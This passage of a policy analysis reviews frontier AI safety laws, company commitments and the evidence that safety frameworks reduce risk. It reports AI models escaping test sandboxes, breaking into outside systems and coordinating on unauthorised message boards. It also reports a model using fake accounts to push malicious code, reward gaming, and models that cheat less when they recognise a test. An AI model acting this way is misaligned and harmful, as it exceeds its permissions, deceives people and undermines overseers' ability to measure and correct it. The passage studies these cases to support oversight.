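The reason appears to be the definition of a "critical safety incident". Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without causing any harm, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to bring it out. The break-in injured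 nobody. New York copied the definition, so its shorter deadline wouldn't have made OpenAI report the incident either.

Lawmakers narrowed the California bill shortly before they passed it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they limited some categories of incident to cases in which harm had occurred, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let developers send their assessments of internal models to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

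SB 53's whistleblower provisions now protect only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) criticises this narrowing in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who works on a chatbot's speed and comes across a falsified safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employees SB 53 does cover have strong protection, though. Once they show that reporting a danger probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

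The laws also miss some developers. A company with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalties in both states apply only to large developers. The laws do not cover models trained with computing power below a set threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which were below the threshold at the time even though the US government had found in tests that they were far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

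Older laws may fill some of these gaps. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of violating a California law against computer fraud in the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by pointing out that its model acted autonomously. If they win, developers could be liable for incidents that they don't even have to report under SB 53. California's first public summary of reported incidents is due in January 2027, so outsiders still know little about how SB 53 works in practice.

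### A "morally binding" commitment in Washington

The US federal government doesn't regulate the development of frontier models, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* points out. Instead, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies met at the end of September 2026 and signed a *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists the signatories as Trump, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

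The commitment has four points. Each company promises controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and that stop the models from hacking into systems. It also promises to empower an internal team to make sure those controls work. The other two points cover independent audits and an independent board-level committee that reviews reports on the controls.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Zuckerberg described it as a start. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a House task force's earlier proposals were already obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

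Most company frameworks lack an internal audit of AI risk or a board committee with real authority. The commitment addresses these gaps, which are among the worst, but a company could appoint a committee of friendly directors and a lenient auditor and still claim to have kept its promise.

The agreement could gain some legal force indirectly. If a large developer knowingly made a false claim that its controls met the commitment, California's attorney general might treat the claim as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

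### Proposals for stronger federal rules

The proposals before Congress differ mainly in what happens after a poor test result. The FRONTIER Act would require embedded evaluators, which goes further than the laws in California and New York. Those laws only require a developer to describe its approach to using third parties, so it could choose to use them very little.

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal regulation. OpenAI wanted to build on the state laws and make CAISI, the government's testing centre, the main federal institution for frontier AI safety, as Zvi explains in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Anthropic proposed a system similar to aircraft certification. Under its plan, the government could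 block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

Anthropic later circulated a weaker bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no licence. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

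Changing who bears the burden of proof could determine whether a model is released after an inconclusive test. If the developer has to pass the test before release, the model could stay off the market until someone runs a bigger trial, but if the government has to prove imminent catastrophe, the developer could almost certainly go ahead. The bill's override of state laws also matters a great deal while Congress has passed nothing comparable, because it could remove existing duties along with conflicting ones.

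OpenAI asked for more in September. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities, and said it would support state laws until Congress acts. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists what it wanted, including:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules on reporting incidents;
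- mandatory monitoring for misalignment;
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls;
- an evaluation of alignment that a model must pass before deployment.

The written notice would cover incidents that SB 53 misses, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The last item is the most ambitious, because it would apparently stop some releases. But nobody yet has a reliable test of whether a model is aligned, so its effect would depend on who sets the pass mark.

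OpenAI also endorsed four California bills on independent assessment, standards for AI auditors, biological threats and the protection of young people. Newsom signed two of them. But OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that states shouldn't manage significant national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. This is reasonable as far as expertise goes, since federal agencies have classified information that a state emergency office lacks. However, it would leave no American authority able to require such a review until Congress acts.

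Microsoft, which did not sign the Joint Commitment, made the broadest proposal in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research on their own, with stronger safeguards as they become more autonomous. The proposal would give governments authority in advance to restrict access to computing power or impose stronger public control if a capability became too dangerous to leave to private decisions.

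Some of Microsoft's proposals apply to companies that don't build models. Cloud providers would have to check who is buying enough computing power to train a frontier model, much as banks check who is opening an account. High-risk systems would need a "safety brake" outside the model that can pause or shut it down. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it is proposing duties for itself, although a large provider can afford such checks more easily than a small one. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI look only at developers, so their scores would not cover these measures.

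### China, the United Nations and a rating of countries

China's AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026. A national standards committee wrote the first two versions as guidance, not law. Both divide risks into those that come from the technology itself and those that come from its use. Version 2.0, published in 2025, puts more emphasis on loss of control and wider social effects, such as job losses. Like a company's safety framework, the Chinese framework covers severe risks, but it is addressed to a whole industry and doesn't commit a named developer to a particular threshold.

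China's binding rules mostly cover the content that AI services produce, so a Chinese developer can face firmer rules about what a chatbot writes than about whether it could help someone make a weapon. China's 2023 measures on generative AI make providers responsible for the content their services produce and require security assessments of services that could influence public opinion. Another regulation requires labels on AI-generated content.

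In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a group led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) proposes a global system centred on the United Nations. The group wrote it for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. They argue that national rules can't contain risks that cross borders, and that countries with less AI capacity should have equal opportunities to develop and use AI and a real voice in governing it. Company frameworks do almost nothing to address this inequality, since a developer can follow every threshold in its policy while most countries have no influence over what it builds.

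The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax but none of the leading American developers, and the text criticises export controls on AI technology. Agreement between the United States and China would therefore be difficult even if both accepted the safety proposals. The group also cites as evidence a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so they partly reflect greater press interest in AI.

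The Global Index on Responsible AI takes an even wider view. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, rate countries, not companies, on 38 indicators in five dimensions:

- inclusion and diversity;
- ethics and sustainability;
- labour and skills;
- trust and safety;
- the use of AI in public services.

Each dimension covers government policy, the involvement of civil society, and background conditions such as the rule of law. A government loses points if it uses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

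This idea of responsibility is very different from the one in company frameworks. Only one of the index's 17 policy indicators is "Safety and security"; others cover subjects such as gender equality, retraining for workers and public procurement. A country could score well without any rules on models that help to make biological weapons, and AI companies have little influence over some of the conditions the index measures, such as how many people can afford a phone. But the index does measure whether governments prepare for the effects on jobs and public services, which OpenAI largely leaves to them in its promises of shared prosperity.

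### Which dimensions have become duties

In the table, "aim" means a promise or recommendation that nobody can enforce. "Report" means a legal duty to disclose something, and "limit" means a rule about what a developer does that a public authority can enforce. Brackets mark what a proposal would create if governments adopted it. A dash means the instrument has no main provision on the matter. The table leaves out the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill, which Congress could still change a great deal.

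| Instrument | Severe risks | Model theft | Outside review | Whistleblowers | Benefits and jobs | Stopping a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Aim | Aim | Aim | – | Aim | Aim |
| EU AI Act and code | Limit | Limit | Limit, with exceptions | Limit | – | Limit |
| SB 53 | Report | Report | Report | Limit | Aim | – |
| RAISE Act | Report | Report | Report | – | – | – |
| Joint Commitment | Aim | – | Aim | – | – | – |
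| OpenAI's September proposal | (Limit) | (Limit) | (Limit) | – | – | (Limit) |
| Microsoft's proposal | (Limit) | – | (Limit) | – | – | (Limit) |
| China's framework | Aim | – | – | – | Aim | – |
| UN-centred proposal | (Aim) | – | – | – | (Aim) | – |
| Global Index | Scores countries | – | – | – | Scores countries | – |

The state laws can also create limits indirectly. If a developer's framework includes a rule against releasing a certain kind of model, California can enforce that rule as long as it stays in the framework.

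Company frameworks are still much more specific about danger than the laws are. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a level of ability at which a model needs more protection, a standard for protecting its weights, or a point at which work must stop. Some company thresholds also address risks that the state laws barely cover. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. In California and New York, a "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident with many casualties or enormous damage, so a gradual loss of control over research might never qualify.

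Laws are stronger than company frameworks on honesty and the treatment of people. A law can make it illegal for a developer to mislead the public and give a dismissed employee the right to sue, which a company's safety framework cannot do. SB 53 also requires developers that redact a published document to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. Large developers that train frontier models must write a framework even if they never volunteered to.

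The frameworks, laws and agreements that mention sharing the benefits of AI include it as an aim, not a requirement. The closest to an exception is CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 53 requires a state consortium to plan, but that part of the act takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

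## Is there evidence that these frameworks make development safer?

Laws that make developers follow their safety frameworks help only if following a framework makes serious harm less likely. Most of the evidence is about easier questions, such as whether experts approve of the practices or whether companies do what they promised.

### What experts agreed on in 2023

A few months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Of the 92 people they invited, 51 replied, and about half of those worked at AI companies. The respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI developers should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

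The average rating was 1.39, and all but one of the practices had majority support. Seven had 98% support, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Respondents gave the lowest rating, 0.4, to developers notifying one another before deploying powerful systems.

Schuett and colleagues suspect that agreement was this broad partly because their statements were abstract. For example, someone who wants a two-day audit and someone who wants a six-month one can both agree that developers should commission audits. They also acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and say that future surveys could include people from aviation and nuclear power.

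Even a perfect sample couldn't have shown that the practices work, because in 2023 nobody had seen how developers that adopted them fared compared with those that didn't. Experts can agree on a sensible theory and be wrong. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which seemed an obvious way to prevent sudden death. A trial then found that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die.

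The survey's ranking also looks imperfect in hindsight. Treating internal deployments much like external ones scored only 1.0 and containing models scored 1.3, but both would have been useful in 2026, when models that companies were still testing got into other organisations' systems.

### Whether companies kept their promises

A framework can't change much if the company ignores it, so compliance is worth measuring. The most systematic study of compliance covers an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, which companies made to the White House from July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on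 about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly arranged to share non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

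Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The study gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

These figures measure public evidence of compliance, so they can understate or overstate actual compliance. A company with excellent security might score zero because it keeps the details secret. But the average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, largely because companies that don't make such models got full marks. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

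A high score also doesn't show that the commitment changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which any company selling a model would want to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether it led them to change anything.

Checking a promise is harder still when people disagree about what it means. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that high cybersecurity risk alone didn't trigger those safeguards, but Fortune (2026) reports that the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". An outsider therefore can't tell whether OpenAI kept its promise. Under the five-part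 test, the problem is the unclear trigger, which OpenAI could have clarified in one sentence before the release.

### Would the company have done it anyway?

Companies have sometimes taken burdensome precautions when their frameworks called for them. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August 2026. But it is hard to tell what each company would have done without a framework.

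The Anthropic case is more convincing because the company released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the stronger safeguards. If Anthropic had been acting only out of general caution, it might have protected both models. Still, a company with no written policy might also have given its strongest model the most protection.

OpenAI's pause is harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) points out that it came less than a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, which gave the company a strong reason to be careful regardless of what its framework required.

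Companies also take substantial precautions that aren't required by any threshold. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several that the company took before it learned of its own incidents. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic doesn't attribute any of these measures to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

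These examples come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in looking careful when it published them. Even if they are accurate, an expensive safety measure is weak evidence that a framework caused it. Stronger evidence would be a record from the time showing that managers had planned to go ahead but changed their minds because of the framework. Companies have such records in emails and meeting notes, where an auditor could look for them.

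### What the frameworks did in the incidents of 2026

No known incident has caused harm on the scale that these frameworks mainly address, so the best evidence on outcomes comes from smaller failures.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and entered Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Redwood Research, which investigated with METR. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents use such a board and reach the internet without permission. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what that team had seen when they fixed some weaknesses and restarted the tests.

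OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems. An outside partner's test environment had an open internet connection, although the models had been told there was none. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, adds a fourth case, from January, which the first review had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

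| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework required | Security controls during development for models at its High level, and safeguards against misuse before release | Protection against theft and misuse, and regular Risk Reports |
| What the company failed to cover | Its monitors for dangerous behaviour didn't run on these tests | It mostly reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact |
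| How it found the problem | A security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced an attack | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| What it changed | Compulsory monitoring, stronger isolation, and rules on who can stop or restart a run | Real-time blocking of escape attempts, and security practices that outside testers must commit to |

Neither framework caught the problem. Their thresholds and safeguards for released models were little help because the danger came from the tests, which both companies ran with fewer safeguards to find out what the models could do.

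But the companies had safeguards that would probably have helped. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. Anthropic likewise believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. A framework that required monitoring for every test, not only for products, might therefore have prevented much of the trouble.

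Outside testers made a similar mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. In October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most of the paused tests could resume. Requiring outside review is still a good idea, but reviewers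 need safety rules too.

The most useful evidence about what makes models safer comes from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it was possible to cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, on one model and with environments chosen for their flaws, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training. But the experiment had a proper comparison, which no study of a whole framework has had, and it supports the specific practice of finding and repairing faulty training environments.

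### Do better frameworks go with stronger safeguards?

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI compares the safeguards of four leading models. It reports that a reusable way around them cost under $300 to find for Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same attacks found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000.

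The order matches SaferAI's framework scores, in which Anthropic and OpenAI were well ahead of Google DeepMind, and xAI came last of the four. This suggests that the frameworks have at least some connection to what the companies do.

However, this comparison covers only four companies. If frameworks and safeguards were unrelated, the two rankings would still match about one time in 12, counting the two strongest models as tied. A common cause could also explain the match. A company that cares about misuse will probably write a longer policy and hire more people to build safeguards, and the safeguards might be just as good if it had never published the policy.

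Changes over time could help separate these explanations. If a developer rewrote its framework to require a particular level of resistance to attack, and its next model was much harder to break while its rivals' models weren't, the rule would look more important. A single comparison from July 2026 can't show such changes.

### Tests that models recognise

All of this depends on measurements that are becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In the institute's technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected.

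A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but the evidence is thin and somewhat worrying. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Its rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. The task was artificial, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

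Even so, the figures show how models could appear to become safer when they have not. Suppose two models both cheat on 34% of tasks they think are real and 7% of tasks they think are tests. The older model recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 80%. Testers would measure a cheating rate of about 29% for the older model and 12% for the newer one. A company could report that it had more than halved cheating, even though the newer model would cheat on real tasks as often as the older one.

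Anthropic's investigators judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The same uncertainty affects the UK institute's incident. Newer Claude models behaved better on the same kind of test, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognised the test.

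An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests than in real work, even if nobody intends it to. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory tests and cut emissions only during them, though Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software to cheat. Researchers helped to expose this by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers could similarly check whether a model's test results predict what monitors find in its real work.

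### Writing to the scorecard

Companies can also raise their scores without becoming safer. SaferAI publishes its criteria, so a developer can gain points by adding a paragraph on each one it has missed. The scorecard improves safety only if those additions lead to changes in practice, such as a new auditor or a better safeguard.

Evidence from outside the document can separate the two cases. A scorer could check whether a developer that added a promise about audits has since received any audit reports. The scorer could also keep some criteria secret until scoring is finished, much as FAR.AI holds back some of its attacks. A developer that had prepared only for the published criteria would then do noticeably worse on the hidden ones.

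### The argument from aviation and nuclear power

Supporters of frameworks often point to older industries. Airlines and nuclear operators assess hazards in advance, report failures and accept outside inspection, and flying has become extremely safe. These practices are a reasonable guide to what to try first, because they have survived decades of use by people with strong reasons to drop anything useless.

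But those industries adopted much more than written policies. In the United States, an independent agency investigates aircraft accidents, and regulators can ground a type of aircraft. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA and usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. A framework that a company writes, interprets and enforces itself lacks most of this. Aviation's record is therefore better evidence for strong regulation than for voluntary frameworks. Engines, navigation and training also improved over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much any one rule contributed.

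AI also differs in ways that make safety harder to measure:

- Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades and millions of flights, while developers replace their leading models within months. The AI Security Institute thinks that progress has already outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk.
- Everyone notices a plane crash. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed that a model had been in their systems.
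- An aircraft wing doesn't behave better because it is in a test rig.
- Aircraft makers can wait for certification. AI testers are short of time and computing power, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

Nuclear power is closer to AI in that its worst accidents are too rare to give a reliable rate. Operators therefore study near misses and estimate how often several failures might coincide. AI developers could treat the 2026 incidents in the same way. But carefully following a safety assessment offers little protection if the assessment is wrong about the danger. The owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, for example, had assessed it against a tsunami of under six metres, but the one that hit in 2011 was about 14 metres high.

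### How to measure the effect of a rule

Comparing incident rates before and after New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 would be a poor test of the law, because other safety measures are changing at about the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls in the second half of 2026, and leading developers have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December. If incidents fell in 2027, researchers could not tell which change caused the drop. Companies also tend to adopt rules after an unusually bad period, and the next period would probably be better even if the rules did nothing.

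A comparison group would help. Suppose a developer introduces compulsory live monitoring in half of its research projects in March and in the rest in September. These figures for the months before and after March are invented:

| Serious incidents per million runs | Before March | March to August |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with the new rule | 40 | 16 |
| Projects still waiting | 36 | 30 |

Incidents fell by 24 per million in projects under the new rule and by 6 per million in projects still waiting for it, so the best estimate of the rule's effect is a reduction of 18 per million. This assumes that incident rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which is more believable if the developer chooses by lottery which projects adopt it first.

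Serious incidents are rare, so the study would have to be large. Anthropic's first review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Researchers would need about 1.1 million runs with a rule, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rule had halved this rate. They would need more in practice, because incidents come in clusters. Four of the six runs involved the same test and the same victim. The study could be smaller if it counted less serious events, such as blocked attempts to leave a test environment.

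Researchers would also have to count incidents the same way throughout. New monitoring finds problems that the old monitoring missed, so recorded incidents could rise even if a rule works. Researchers could save the transcripts from both periods and search them all with one detector, as Anthropic did with its old transcripts. They should also check some by hand, since a detector may miss a later model's new tricks.

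The rate of unauthorised actions depends heavily on what the models were doing. Mythos 5 took such actions in about one in five of the UK institute's runs, thousands of times the rate in Anthropic's review. However, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and tested only one model. To compare groups of runs, researchers would therefore need to know each group's number of runs, model, task, internet access and safeguards.

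Public reports contain little of this information. According to Mission Local, a state official confirmed to legislators that SB 53 didn't require a report on the OpenAI break-in. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that even when state laws require a report, they require little more than a date and a short summary. They want reports to cover how well the developer had secured the test, what instructions and incentives the model had, how long the developer took to notice and stop the incident, and whether it had seen earlier warnings. They also suggest letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports, so that a company that looks hard for problems isn't punished for finding them.

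Developers regularly send California summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries could become a useful source if the state asked for incident counts and the number of runs in a standard form. Currently, a developer can satisfy the requirement with a summary that includes neither.

Companies have shown that they can share much more when they choose to. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research over a thousand unredacted transcripts for their investigation. For a cross-company report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Repeating this exercise every six months and reporting the number of runs could show whether any company is getting safer, which a single count can't.

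When engineers can add a safeguard to only a few projects at a time, some projects have to wait. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI brought its research back gradually because some systems needed more work than others. A developer could study the safeguard during such a rollout by upgrading the most dangerous projects first and drawing lots for the order of the rest. If it could protect every project at once, there would be a good objection to leaving half of them without the safeguard for the sake of a study.
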